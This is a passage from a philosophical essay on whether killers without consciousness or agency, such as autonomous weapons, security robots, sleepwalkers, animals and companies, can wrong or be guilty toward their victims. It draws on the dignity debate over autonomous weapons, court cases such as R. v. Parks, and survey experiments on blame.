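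If they are right about even one case, the fact that someone is liable to defensive harm doesn't show that he would wrong a victim. Their proposal doesn't make the falling man liable, because he isn't acting and so can't act impermissibly. Anyone who accepts the proposal and still wants to move the awning will need an argument like Lang's.

It also seems possible to wrong people without acting wrongly overall. McMahan describes a pilot in a just war who is morally justified in bombing a military site, although he knows the blast will kill some civilians just across the border in a neutral country. The civilians have an anti-aircraft gun, and it seems permissible for them to shoot him down even though his attack is justified. He infringes their right not to be killed, and McMahan holds that the victims of such an attack are wronged. So the wrongdoer that a wrong requires need not act wrongly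 overall but must, unlike the boulder, be able to owe the victim a duty.

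## Whether being killed by something that feels nothing violates dignity

If only something with duties can wrong anyone, a security robot without duties can't wrong the woman it hits. Yet many people feel it is especially bad for a machine to decide that a person will die, even if it picks the right person. They often say this violates the victim's dignity.

Most of the debate is about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human involvement. In November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two years developing international rules for these weapons but left open whether the rules would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed, according to Khaama Press'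 *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

Many objections to autonomous weapons depend on how well they work. A weapon that can't tell a farmer with a spade from a soldier with a rifle will kill the wrong people, but better sensors might solve that. The objection from dignity would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Rosert and Sauer recommend it in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* partly because it is harder to answer with better technology.

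### What a machine cannot grasp

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, raised the objection with the United Nations, asking whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they would save lives overall (Heyns, 2013, *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*).

Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, argues that being killed by a machine that chooses its own targets violates a person's dignity. Everyone has a right not to be killed arbitrarily. Following the philosopher Peter Asaro, Heyns holds that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has thought about it and concluded that it is necessary. People have no authority to kill without thinking, so they can't pass that authority on to a machine. The machine can't do the thinking for them either, because it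 has "no understanding of the importance of life, and of the implications of taking it". Its killings are therefore arbitrary, even if it kills only enemy soldiers whom people could lawfully kill.

Heyns adds that dignity requires others to take each person seriously as an irreplaceable individual, whereas the machine reduces its target to an object to be destroyed. Dignity is a vague idea, and Sharkey (2018) lists several critics who object to basing the case against autonomous weapons on it, but Heyns's complaint is fairly specific. He compares programming such a weapon with passing a law that imposes the death penalty on everyone who meets certain criteria. The legislators have decided in advance that there will be no reason to spare any of these people, whom they have never seen.

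Heyns admits that some people don't understand the importance of life either. A soldier who shoots a man as casually as he would shoot a tin can seems to treat him no better than a machine would. Heyns answers that machines by their nature can never have this understanding. That may be a reason to prefer human soldiers in general, but it is hard to see how it helps this victim that other soldiers would have understood what they were doing.

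Heyns argues that it matters to a victim's dignity whether a human or a machine fires the missile, even though the victim is just as dead either way. He says that knowing a machine might one day kill you affects your dignity while you are alive. He also sees a life as a story whose ending matters, and thinks being killed by a machine is a worse ending. But a boulder doesn't understand what it is doing either, and few people would say that a landslide violates its victims' dignity. If being killed by a robot violates dignity and being killed by a boulder doesn't, the reason may be that somebody deployed the robot.

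Heyns's view could also lead to more deaths. He accepts that machines may one day choose targets better than soldiers do, but he would still forbid fully autonomous weapons. If soldiers carrying out an attack would kill fifteen civilians by mistake and machines would kill ten, Heyns would send the soldiers, and five more people would die. Those five would presumably have preferred to survive, even though Heyns says that the right to life protects a dignified life and not mere survival.

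### How the machine chooses

Drones with and without a human pilot can fire the same missile and leave the same burnt bodies. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, conclude that the indignity must lie in how the machine selects its victim.

Renic and Schwarz describe how a weapon's makers might train it to identify enemies, using images that people have labelled. The weapon processes each image as an array of numbers for colour and brightness. When it detects somebody new, it calculates how likely he is to belong to the category "enemy". It may also use data about his behaviour to find patterns that set him apart from people classified as harmless. So he may die because he resembles a pattern, whatever he intended. Renic and Schwarz argue that people should not have to face systems that "lack the capacity to properly assess and weigh their moral worth".

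Renic and Schwarz show that people also kill by category. In Vietnam, American commanders measured success by counting bodies, and almost anyone in loose black clothing could be taken for an enemy. A source in American intelligence said that to the analysts who tracked people for drone strikes, each target was "just a 'selector'". Renic and Schwarz reply that a machine can't try to judge its targets properly, whereas people can, though they often fail.

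This is a strong objection to a weapon that only matches patterns, but it may not apply to everything that lacks consciousness. A zombie soldier could notice that a man was carrying a spade, ask him what he was doing and let him go. Renic and Schwarz also say that these weapons have no concept of another person as a subject. On Véliz's view of moral understanding, a zombie would lack that concept too, but on Semler's it might not.

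### Missing thought or missing consciousness

Michael Haiden, a doctoral student at the University of Hohenheim, argues in *Non-conscious on conscious violence* (2025) that critics object to the machine's lack of consciousness, although they often describe it as a lack of thought. The essay was shortlisted for the 2025 Berggruen Prize competition.

Haiden imagines a weapon whose highest goal is to protect human life. It never shoots out of fear or revenge, and it would risk its own destruction to avoid killing anyone. It reasons about the value of life and considers it more reliably than an exhausted soldier might. Haiden asks whether Heyns would accept such a weapon. If not, the problem can't be that the weapon doesn't think. Haiden suggests the problem is that it can't *feel* the weight of its decision and won't have to live with it afterwards.

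Haiden also thinks consciousness explains why the victim has dignity. He borrows an example from the philosopher Uriah Kriegel about a customer who is rude to a waiter. The customer treats the waiter as a minor character in the customer's story, but the waiter has his own view of the world and is the main character in his own life. Haiden thinks a machine without consciousness can't appreciate this about anyone. It may take great care to keep a person alive, but only as an object it has the goal of preserving.

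The imaginary weapon is a good test because it shows that someone could object to a machine that thinks very well. But not all of Heyns's reasons depend on consciousness, because he also objects to the decision to impose a mandatory death penalty, which conscious legislators make.

A killing can also be very undignified when the killer is conscious. Lions can feel hunger and pain, yet few deaths seem more degrading than being thrown to them by a Roman official. A lion can't see a prisoner as the main character in his own life, so a killer's ability to feel isn't enough to preserve the victim's dignity. Haiden could answer that a killer needs both feeling and an understanding of what a person is. But if Semler is right that a being can understand morality without feeling anything, Haiden would still have to explain why feeling is also needed.

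### Four attempts to explain the indignity

Haiden then asks why being killed by something without consciousness should violate a person's dignity. He considers four explanations and finds that none shows that such a killing always does.

One worry is that autonomous weapons could change how we see our enemies. If we can kill people by pressing a button, we may come to think of them as vermin, a comparison that Heyns mentions in his 2013 report. Haiden calls this speculative, and says we could guard against it by counting and reviewing the deaths and making leaders justify each use of the weapons. Renic and Schwarz give some reason to take the worry more seriously, quoting Barack Obama as saying that the American drone programme had started to become "too easy" and that he had to remind people it wasn't target practice. But human pilots flew those drones, so the example shows that distance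 and routine can make people careless about killing, not that it matters whether the killer is conscious.

Heyns also objects that nobody can plead with a machine for mercy. Haiden replies that engineers could program many of these weapons to stop attacking anyone who throws down their arms. Surrendering to such a machine might be safer than surrendering to soldiers, who sometimes torture or kill their prisoners.

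This is a good answer about surrender, but mercy is different. In December 1943, a German pilot named Franz Stigler came across a badly damaged Allied bomber. He could have shot it down and qualified for a medal, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns uses the story to show that people sometimes hold back when the law allows them to kill. Engineers might program a weapon to spare damaged aircraft too, but Heyns suspects that buyers will want weapons that use all the force the law permits. That problem would come from what armies want rather than from the weapons' lack of feeling.

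The weapons might instead violate the dignity of the people who use them, by taking moral decisions out of their hands. Haiden answers that somebody still decides to launch the weapon, and that generals far from the battlefield can act morally or immorally. This answer works for a commander who chooses a particular target, but less well for an operator who has only seconds to overrule a machine he doesn't fully understand and has learned to trust, a situation Renic and Schwarz fear will arise. Even if the operator does lose dignity, that doesn't explain how the weapon violates the dignity of the person it kills.

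The explanation Haiden finds most promising is that using such a weapon expresses disrespect for its victims. Suppose a newspaper sends a critic with no appreciation of music to review a piano concert. She works hard and means well, but Haiden thinks the newspaper has wronged the pianist. Similarly, an army might show disrespect for people by killing them with something that can't appreciate life, even if nobody in the army thinks of them as vermin.

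Haiden is doubtful because the same act can express different things. The pianist might be pleased because this critic has many readers and could help his career. Sending machines could likewise express concern for people's lives if it made war less cruel. Haiden concludes that we have to settle which acts express respect for conscious beings before we can say whether autonomous weapons violate dignity.

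This shows that killing by machine doesn't have to express disrespect, but it may do so as things are. Spitting on a grave is an insult only because of what people take it to mean, and it is still wrong. The critic is a better reason for doubt, because she is conscious and lacks only an appreciation of music. If she is like the machine, then an army also disrespects its enemies when it sends soldiers who care nothing for human life.

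### Who does the wronging

In Haiden's example, the newspaper, rather than the critic, wrongs the pianist. The critic does her best with a job that somebody else should have had. If autonomous weapons are similar, the people who send them are the ones who wrong the victims. Heyns needs to say something like this too, since he holds that robots aren't moral agents and so can't be responsible for what they do.

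Some defenders of autonomous weapons agree that only people matter here, and use this against the dignity objection. Renic and Schwarz discuss Deane Baker and Kevin Jon Heller, who argue that the weapons don't decide anything and only carry out what people have decided. If so, using one is no more an insult than firing a guided missile. Renic and Schwarz prefer Thompson Chengeta's reply that people who build a machine to make all the critical decisions have handed it their own responsibility for judgement. They continue the argument with Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025).

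Both sides could be partly right. Perhaps the machine doesn't decide as a person does, and the people who sent it have arranged for nobody to decide about this particular victim. Semler argues in her thesis that delegating a moral decision to a present-day AI system turns what should have been an action into mere behaviour. If the outcome is unjust, the victim can blame someone only for an earlier decision, such as the decision to use the system.

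Semler allows that a person might accept this. For example, an employee might prefer a machine to decide whether to fire her, provided she could get compensation for an unfair dismissal. But the employee should make that choice, not her employer. Semler thinks people should keep control of autonomous weapons because so much is at stake for the potential victims. This seems a better explanation than Haiden's, because it doesn't depend on what sending the machine expresses.

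If the wrong lies in the killer's lack of feeling, the victim of the zombie in the hut suffered an indignity that she would not have suffered if a human being had smothered her for the same money. That is hard to believe, because a human murderer who knew from experience what a life is worth, and took hers anyway, seems to show her at least as little respect. If the wrong lies instead in sending the killer, she suffered no extra indignity, because nobody sent the zombie. So the objection is more convincing when it is about the people who send the machine.

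The robot in the hut is a less clear case. Its owner may have wronged his guests even before it hit anyone, by letting a machine decide when to use force on them. But if he never expected it to use deadly force, he was probably careless rather than contemptuous.

### Keeping some decisions with people

The case for sending a machine would be stronger if the machine were a moral agent. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) imagines future AI systems that act for moral reasons but feel nothing. She argues that we would still sometimes have reason to prefer a human decision-maker, because these systems would differ from humans in two ways.

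These agents would differ from human agents in moral status, since Semler assumes here that they could wrong us but we couldn't wrong them. They would also differ in emotion. Human agents can feel guilt and sympathy, whereas these agents would have at most something that served the same function.

In her thesis, Semler argues that these differences matter for some decisions but not others. She thinks a machine that was a moral agent could decide as well as a human mechanic whether to move a customer up the queue so that the customer can get home to a sick cat. But she thinks a military commander who decides whether to send a soldier on a dangerous mission should be human, because soldiers need to trust one another and feel that they are in it together, and because the commander should have to live with the decision if the soldier dies. She would also keep machines off juries, partly because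 a juror should be someone who could one day be in the defendant's place.

The commander in this example is risking the life of a soldier on her own side. She doesn't have the same bond with an enemy soldier, but it may still matter that whoever decides to kill him can feel how serious that decision is. The point about jurors might apply here too. Heyns also suggests that soldiers may kill others only because they put themselves at risk. But drone pilots and distant generals take little risk, so his argument would count against them too.

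Semler's conclusion is weaker than Heyns's. She argues only that we have reason to prefer human decision-makers in some cases, and leaves open whether anyone has a right to one. She also compares people with machines that are equally good at the job, so her argument doesn't rule out sending machines if they would kill ten civilians and soldiers would kill fifteen. Nor does it imply that the ten would suffer an indignity they would have escaped if soldiers had killed them.

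## How the law treats sleepwalkers, objects, animals and companies that kill

Courts have dealt with killers much like some of those in the hut. They have acquitted a sleepwalker, hanged pigs, confiscated carts and fined companies. Their verdicts can't prove a philosophical view, because judges and juries also have to consider public safety and what the evidence can establish. But the verdicts show how people answered the question when somebody had died and they had to respond.

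### Ken Parks

In the early hours of 24 May 1987, a 23-year-old Canadian named Kenneth Parks drove about 23 kilometres to the home of his wife's parents, who were asleep. He strangled his father-in-law until the man lost consciousness, and he beat his mother-in-law and stabbed her to death. Then he drove to a police station and said he had just killed two people, although his father-in-law survived. Parks had cut through tendons in both hands, but *Homicidal Somnambulism* (Broughton, Billings and colleagues, 1994) reports that he felt no pain until he had been at the station for several minutes.

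Parks was under great strain. He had gambled heavily, stolen about $30,000 from his employer and lost his job, and he was due to discuss this with his in-laws later that day. But he had no apparent reason to kill them. They had supported him through his troubles, and his mother-in-law called him her "gentle giant".

Parks's doctors considered epilepsy, drugs, psychosis and a made-up story before they consulted a sleep specialist, who also doubted at first that anyone could do all this while sleepwalking. There was a lot of circumstantial evidence for it. Parks had walked and talked in his sleep since childhood, a brother had once caught him by the leg as he was about to climb out of a window, and many of his relatives had similar problems. He hadn't slept on the Friday night and had played rugby on the Saturday, so he would have slept unusually deeply, while his worries would have tended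 to disturb him. Recordings of his sleep in jail showed a lot of deep sleep and frequent sudden shifts from it to wakefulness, a pattern typical of sleepwalkers. He gave the same account in at least seven interviews, although investigators tried to make him contradict himself.

Broughton and colleagues conclude that he was almost certainly sleepwalking. They admit that formal proof is impossible in such cases, because nobody was recording his brain activity at the time.

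At the trial, five doctors testified for the defence. The prosecution had experts listening in court but chose not to call them. The jury acquitted Parks of murder, the judge acquitted him of attempted murder, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the result in *R. v. Parks* (1992). The verdict doesn't settle what state Parks was in. Pressman warns in *Disorders of arousal from sleep and violent behavior* against treating jury verdicts as scientific proof that someone was sleepwalking.

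### What automatism excuses

Parks's defence was automatism, the legal term for behaviour that isn't under a person's conscious control. The Canadian judges quoted a definition by the English judge Lord Denning, which covers muscle movements without any control by the mind, as in a spasm, and acts by a person who isn't conscious of what he is doing, as in sleepwalking or after a blow to the head.

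A person can be aware of a movement without being able to control it. If a doctor taps my knee, I may watch my leg jerk and be unable to stop it. If the kick somehow killed the doctor, I would have a defence too. So being conscious of a movement isn't enough to make someone guilty of it. Parks seems to have lacked both awareness and control, so we can't tell from his acquittal alone which of them mattered.

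Justice La Forest of the Supreme Court explained that automatism isn't strictly a defence. The prosecution must always prove that the defendant acted voluntarily. Once the defendant has produced some evidence of automatism, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. On this account, an element of the crime was missing in Parks's case, whatever his intentions, so there was no crime to excuse.

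The judges nevertheless wrote that Parks killed his mother-in-law. Chief Justice Lamer said that Parks had "innocently" committed an act of violence that resulted in her death. This is close to Hyman's view that someone can act in his sleep, though not voluntarily.

Parks's freedom also depended on the cause of his automatism. If automatism comes from a "disease of the mind", the verdict is insanity, which can lead to detention in a hospital. Judges decide what counts as such a disease. They have asked whether the condition is likely to make the person violent again, and whether it comes from within the person or from something external, such as a blow.

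La Forest thought the second test worked badly for sleepwalkers, because ordinary stress might affect a sleeping person as concussion affects someone who is awake. On the first test, Broughton had testified that the risk of another violent episode was "infinitesimal". But La Forest accepted that sleepwalking might count as a disease of the mind in a case with different evidence. The English Court of Appeal had treated it as one the year before, in the case of a man named Burgess who hit a friend on the head with a video recorder after they both fell asleep watching a video. A defence expert told the court that Burgess's condition was pathological and could recur.

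Burgess may have been no more aware of what he was doing than Parks was. Their verdicts differed because of what the doctors said about illness and future danger, so the difference is weak evidence about how much either man was to blame. Even in Parks's case, Lamer wanted the trial judge to consider imposing conditions, such as regular visits to a sleep specialist, but most of the court refused.

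Grant and Spitz, in *Criminal Law-Defences-Automatism*, complained that the judgment did not clarify the line between sane and insane automatism. Canadian courts have since made it harder for defendants who claim automatism to go free. According to *R. v. Luedecke (J.)*, a 1999 ruling requires trial judges to start by assuming that automatism comes from a disease of the mind.

A person can also be at fault for getting into such a state. In *R. v. Sullivan* (2022), the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed the acquittals of a man who had become violent after voluntarily taking drugs and who pleaded automatism. Within weeks, Parliament changed the law so that a person who lacked control during an attack can still be guilty if he was criminally negligent in becoming so intoxicated. His guilt rests on what he did earlier, while he was still in control.

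### A reason one is conscious of

Hatcher (2022), in *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness*, starts from the Parks case and tries to explain why lacking consciousness should excuse anyone. He argues that people can be blameworthy only for a response to a reason they are conscious of. Responding to a reason includes acting in spite of it. Suppose a thief takes a bag he believes belongs to a poor widow. Her poverty isn't why he takes it, and if anything it makes him hesitate, but he takes it anyway. He is to blame even if she turns out to be rich and had thrown the bag away.

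His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is blameworthy only for exercising some control, which means registering a reason and acting either because of it or in spite of it.
2. Only persons can be blameworthy.
3. Chimpanzees have this sort of control too, since they can detect a rival's motives and attack in response. So blame must require a kind of control that only persons have.
4. What is special about that kind of control is the way in which persons register reasons.
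5. Persons are rational beings, so what is special about the way they register a reason is that they can use it in deliberate reasoning.
6. To have a reason available in that way is to be conscious of it.

Hatcher assumes that Parks had no reasons available to him in this way. Parks's brain must have registered bends in the road, or he would have crashed, but he couldn't think about them or anything else.

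The last step defines consciousness in terms of reasoning, so it resembles access consciousness. Hatcher takes no position on how it relates to phenomenal consciousness. His argument therefore excuses the sleepwalker in the hut, if the sleepwalker was in the same state as Parks. It doesn't excuse the zombie, because the woman's life was available to the zombie as a reason not to smother her, and its reasoning led it to smother her anyway.

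Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's work suggests an objection to the fourth step, as Hatcher acknowledges. Persons may be special because of the kinds of reasons they can register. A dog can't grasp friendship or respect because it can't have the moral education those ideas require. A person who has had that education may respond to moral reasons without being conscious of them, much as a trained quarterback responds to an opening before he has thought about it. In Arpaly's example, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to hand over Jim, an escaped slave, but finds that he can't. She thinks Jim's humanity moves Huck, although he isn't conscious of it as a reason.

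Hatcher replies that the objection works only if moral concepts are too hard for chimpanzees but easy enough for human beings. If the correct moral theory is about causing pain, chimpanzees probably have the concepts it needs. If it is about principles that nobody could reasonably reject, many human beings lack them. He thinks it would be arbitrary to assume that the true theory falls in between. This seems too quick, because small children understand that someone has broken a promise and chimpanzees probably don't, so at least one important moral concept may have the difficulty the objection requires. Hatcher could fairly answer that we would still need a reason to think the correct theory relies on such concepts.

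He is more convincing about Huck, who asks himself how he would feel if he had given Jim up and answers that he would feel bad. Huck can't say what is wrong with betraying Jim, but he is conscious of something that counts against it.

The Parks case can't settle this disagreement, because Arpaly and Schroeder could acquit Parks too. They connect blame with what an act reveals about a person's desires or lack of concern, and nothing suggests that the stabbing revealed any ill will towards a woman Parks loved.

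### What sleepwalkers experience

At Parks's trial, one doctor testified that the cortex, the part of the brain that controls thought and voluntary movement, is effectively in a coma during deep sleep. Hatcher says Parks wasn't conscious of anything. More recent sleep research makes this less certain, at least if "conscious" means having experiences.

Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues (2024), in *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, studied 22 adults with sleepwalking or related disorders. The researchers recorded their sleep on an ordinary night and again after 25 hours awake, using sounds to provoke episodes. Immediately after 57 of the episodes, an examiner called the person by name and asked what they had been experiencing. In 56% of cases, the person described an experience, such as having to save ladybirds from dying or seeing a piece of furniture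 come down from the ceiling. In another 25%, the person had experienced something but couldn't say what. In the remaining 19%, the person reported no experience.

Valomon, De Cuntis and colleagues (2026) found a lower rate in *High-density EEG signature of NREM sleep parasomnia episodes*. People reported an experience after 47% of confusional arousals, partial awakenings in which someone looks around or sits up in confusion. The rate was 33% for simple episodes and 61% for those with more purposeful behaviour. Across all types of episode, including sleep-talking, 36 came with an experience, and in 15 of these the person reported having been aware of their own behaviour.

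These results suggest that complicated behaviour is more likely to come with conscious experience, and driving across a city is very complicated. But they are weak evidence about Parks, because the episodes that Cataldi and colleagues recorded lasted 29 seconds on average and nobody got out of bed, whereas his may have lasted half an hour. He remembered nothing between falling asleep and seeing his mother-in-law's frightened face, but he may have felt something and forgotten it, or felt nothing.

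So Parks isn't a clear example of a killer without phenomenal consciousness. The doctors testified that he couldn't form an intention, understand what he was doing or stop himself, and these seem better reasons for acquitting him than the absence of feeling. Broughton and colleagues mention a medieval woodcutter in Silesia, Bernard Schedmaizig, who woke suddenly, thought he saw an intruder at the foot of the bed, and killed his wife with an axe. If the story is true, he was probably terrified, but it would be strange to think that this feeling made him guiltier than Parks.

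### Stones, carts and pigs

Parks was an ordinary adult whenever he was awake. Some societies have also held proceedings against things that never had a mind.

In the *Laws* (R. G. Bury's 1926 translation), Plato drafts a legal code for an imaginary city. If a mule or another animal kills someone, the relatives must prosecute it for murder, unless it was competing in a public contest. If the officials find it guilty, they kill it and throw its body out of the country. If a lifeless object kills someone, a relative appoints the nearest neighbour to judge it, and if it is found guilty, they throw it over the border. Athens already had a court that heard cases against objects.

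Plato says that by holding the trial, the relative is "making atonement on behalf of himself and all his kindred", so its purpose seems to be to cleanse the family of the pollution of a violent death rather than to blame the object. He exempts lightning and other bolts from heaven, even though they kill as surely as a falling stone does, perhaps because it would be awkward to banish something the gods had sent.

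English law had a similar practice for centuries. When an object or animal caused an accidental death, it became a "deodand", from the Latin for "to be given to God", and the owner forfeited it to the Crown or paid its value. In theory the money went to pious causes. A coroner's jury decided which object or animal had caused the death and what it was worth. In the eighteenth century, the jurist William Blackstone explained that if a man fell to his death while climbing the wheel of a stationary cart, only that wheel was forfeit. If the cart was moving and ran him over, the owner lost the whole cart and its load, because their weight had made the injury worse.

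These rules depended on what caused a death, so a cart that killed someone was forfeit even if its owner was blameless. But juries could set the amount to reflect their view of the owner, and this became expensive for railway companies when trains began to kill people. In 1841, after a train crash in Sonning Cutting killed several passengers, a jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and wagons. Parliament abolished deodands in 1846, and in the same year gave the families of people killed through someone's fault a right to sue for compensation. The new law could help a widow more than confiscating a cart had, and it made liability depend on fault.

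Trials of animals look more like trials of people. In 1386, the authorities at Falaise in Normandy hanged a sow for killing a child. In 1457, a court at Savigny in Burgundy condemned another sow for killing a five-year-old boy. Her six piglets had blood on them, but the court didn't convict them because nobody had proved they had joined in.

It is hard to know what the people at these trials believed. They may have wanted to get rid of a dangerous animal, to warn owners to shut their pigs in, or to show that a child's death mattered, and some may also have been angry with the pig. The excuses a court accepts can help show whether it is blaming something. A human defendant can say that he didn't know what he was doing or couldn't help it. The judges at Savigny considered the piglets' case carefully, but they spared the piglets because it was unclear whether they had taken part. Nobody needed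 to show that the sow understood that killing was wrong.

Pigs can suffer, so hanging one is closer to punishment, as Sparrow understands it, than banishing a stone is. These cases offer some evidence that people have long found it natural to say that a stone, a cart or a pig killed someone, but little support for the idea that something mindless can be guilty.

### Can a company be guilty?

Modern courts can convict a company of a killing, even though it has no body and, on most views, no feelings of its own. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit give the best-known argument that convicting companies makes sense. They argue that a group can form judgements that aren't simply those of its members.

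Suppose three directors have to decide whether to sell a heater. They agree that the company should sell it only if leaks are rare and customers will keep a window open.

| | Are leaks rare? | Will customers open a window? | Should we sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

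If the directors vote on every question, the company's judgements contradict each other, because a majority finds that each condition holds but a majority also votes against selling. The company needs a procedure for making its judgements consistent. One option is for the directors to vote only on the two conditions and accept whatever conclusion follows. The company then sells the heater, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't.

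If the heater kills someone, the second and third directors can each say they opposed selling it, and the first may have made an honest mistake. Each person may therefore bear little blame for a seriously wrong decision, and List and Pettit think we should then hold the company responsible as well. In their view, a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand the considerations on each side, and has enough control to choose between the options. A company can meet these conditions by organising its members well.

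This is a good argument that a company's decisions can differ from its directors' opinions. But a conscious person made every "yes" or "no" judgement in the table, so Bernáth's point about groups still applies. At most, a company shows that a responsible agent doesn't need a consciousness *of its own*.

According to the government's *Explanatory Notes* (2007) on the present law, English courts could previously convict a company of manslaughter only if a "directing mind", a senior individual who embodied the company, was also guilty. This made large companies very hard to convict. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized after leaving port with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The prosecution of its operator collapsed because prosecutors couldn't prove the case against anyone senior enough.

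Parliament replaced that rule with the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*. Under section 1, an organisation is guilty if three things are true:

- The way in which it manages or organises its activities causes a person's death.
- This is a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to that person, meaning that its conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect of it.
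- The way in which senior management ran or organised those activities was a substantial element in the breach.

The *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 Explanatory Notes* state that a company's guilt no longer depends on convicting any individual. The penalty is a fine, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Manslaughter*.

The first conviction came in 2011. Alexander Wright, a 27-year-old geologist, had been taking soil samples in an unsupported pit more than three metres deep when it collapsed and killed him. The court had halted a separate manslaughter case against the director of his employer, Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, because the director was seriously ill, but the jury convicted the company and the judge fined it £385,000. Under the old rule, the prosecution would have had to prove the director's guilt first. The case is a poor illustration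 of List and Pettit's theory, because one man largely ran the small firm and his decisions differed little from the company's.

The statute also doesn't require a jury to find that the company intended or felt anything, because gross negligence depends on how far conduct falls below a standard. Jurors may consider whether attitudes and accepted practices within the organisation encouraged the failure, which is probably as close as the law comes to examining a corporate mind. A company that sold a leaking heater could be guilty of corporate manslaughter under this test, but the offence doesn't support the idea that a company could be a murderer in the full sense.

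### When the killer is a machine

People make a company's decisions, but Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine learns, there may be no person to blame for what it does. We normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they could control it and roughly foresee how it would behave. But a machine that learns changes its own rules, so its makers and users may be unable to predict what it will do. Blaming them would then be unfair, and blaming the machine seems pointless. Matthias called this the responsibility gap.

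Sparrow applied the same reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets. He argued that the programmers may have warned everyone of the risks, and that the commander who sent the weapon couldn't control whom it chose. That leaves only the machine to hold responsible, and he rejected that option because nobody can punish a machine.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reply, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), that we already live with imperfect technologies. A medicine may kill a few of the people who take it, and a bridge may fall in an exceptional storm. People have to decide how much risk is tolerable and ensure that the product stays within that limit. If the security robot in the hut was more dangerous than the limit allowed, its makers or regulators are to blame for the woman's death. If it was within the limit, and the limit was fair to the people it put at risk, her death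 may be nobody's fault, just as if a well-built bridge had fallen on her.

This closes most of the gap, because a death can be nobody's fault without anyone having escaped blame they deserved. It works less well if nobody could estimate the risk, but then there is usually a simpler complaint, that somebody put a machine among sleeping guests without knowing what it would do.

As of late 2026, no legal system appears to let an AI system be guilty of a killing. Canada's definition of homicide requires "a person". The offence in the 2007 Act applies to corporations, police forces, certain government departments, and partnerships, trade unions and employers' associations that employ people. That list could cover the company that made a robot, but not the robot itself. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a legal status for advanced robots as "electronic persons", so that they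 would pay for damage, not so that they could be criminals. By 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems should have no legal personality.

When a machine kills someone, prosecutors look for a human to charge. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided that the company wasn't criminally liable. They charged the safety driver, who was supposed to be watching the road. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

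## What experiments show about ordinary judgements

Prosecutors couldn't charge the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg, but psychologists have asked many people whether they would blame a machine in cases like this. The answers matter because several philosophers rely on claims about what everyone believes, which experiments can test. Bernáth appeals to a widely shared conviction that consciousness matters for responsibility, and Sparrow thought that people typically baulk at holding machines responsible.

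### Experience and agency

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked website visitors to compare thirteen characters, including a baby, an adult man, a family dog, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one question, such as which character was more capable of feeling pain, and respondents answered it for all 78 pairs. The researchers analysed 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people, most of whom were white, Christian and female.

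The answers about 18 mental capacities fell into two groups. One, which the researchers called experience, included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. The other, agency, included self-control, memory, planning and telling right from wrong. God scored high on agency and low on experience. Kismet got about half the maximum score for agency and almost nothing for experience, as Hristova and Grinberg point out in *Should Robots Kill?*

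In another survey, respondents imagined that two characters had each caused a person's death, and chose which deserved more punishment. Their choices correlated strongly with the characters' agency (0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match) and only weakly with their experience (0.22). When respondents instead chose which character it would be more painful to harm, the correlation was 0.85 for experience and 0.26 for agency.

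This gives Semler limited support at most. People seem to connect punishment with planning and self-control rather than with feeling, but respondents only ranked the characters. They could say that a man deserves more punishment than a robot without thinking that the robot deserves any, and someone who thought a frog and a baby equally innocent could choose "both equally". The study also used only thirteen characters, and none was much like the zombie, which has an adult's agency but no experience. God comes closest, but we can probably learn little about zombies from people's views about punishing God.

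Another problem is that the survey defined consciousness as being capable of "having experiences and being aware of things", which could cover both phenomenal and access consciousness. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* reports that consciousness belonged almost equally to both groups, with a loading of 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency. So the survey can't show which kind of consciousness people connect with blame. The two groups may also reflect how these characters differ more than how people understand mental life. A rival account divides mental life into body, heart and mind.

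### Consciousness and free will

Shepherd (2014), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, tested the consciousness requirement more directly. He asked people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to rate from 1 to 6 how far they agreed that someone had acted of his own free will.

In the first experiment, 166 people read about Jim, who punches a man called Larry in a bar. Jim has a condition like blindsight, and Larry is either where Jim can consciously see him or on Jim's blind side. In the second experiment, with 144 people, Jim throws the punch either with a hand he can consciously control or with one he can't. Shepherd also varied whether Jim was described as a man who loves fighting or as a pacifist.

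The third experiment, with 179 people, was about Sal, a humanoid machine that looks, talks and acts just like a human. Sal sees a man leave his wallet in a coffee shop, and either steals it or gives it back. Some people read that machines like Sal actually feel pain, experience emotions and consciously deliberate, while others read that they do none of these things.

| What Shepherd varied | Average rating with consciousness | Average rating without it |
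|---|---|---|
| Awareness of Larry, violent Jim | 5.64 | 4.17 |
| Awareness of Larry, peaceful Jim | 5.06 | 4.21 |
| Conscious control of the hand, violent Jim | 5.80 | 2.91 |
| Conscious control of the hand, peaceful Jim | 5.37 | 2.14 |
| Whether Sal is conscious at all | 4.98 | 2.97 |

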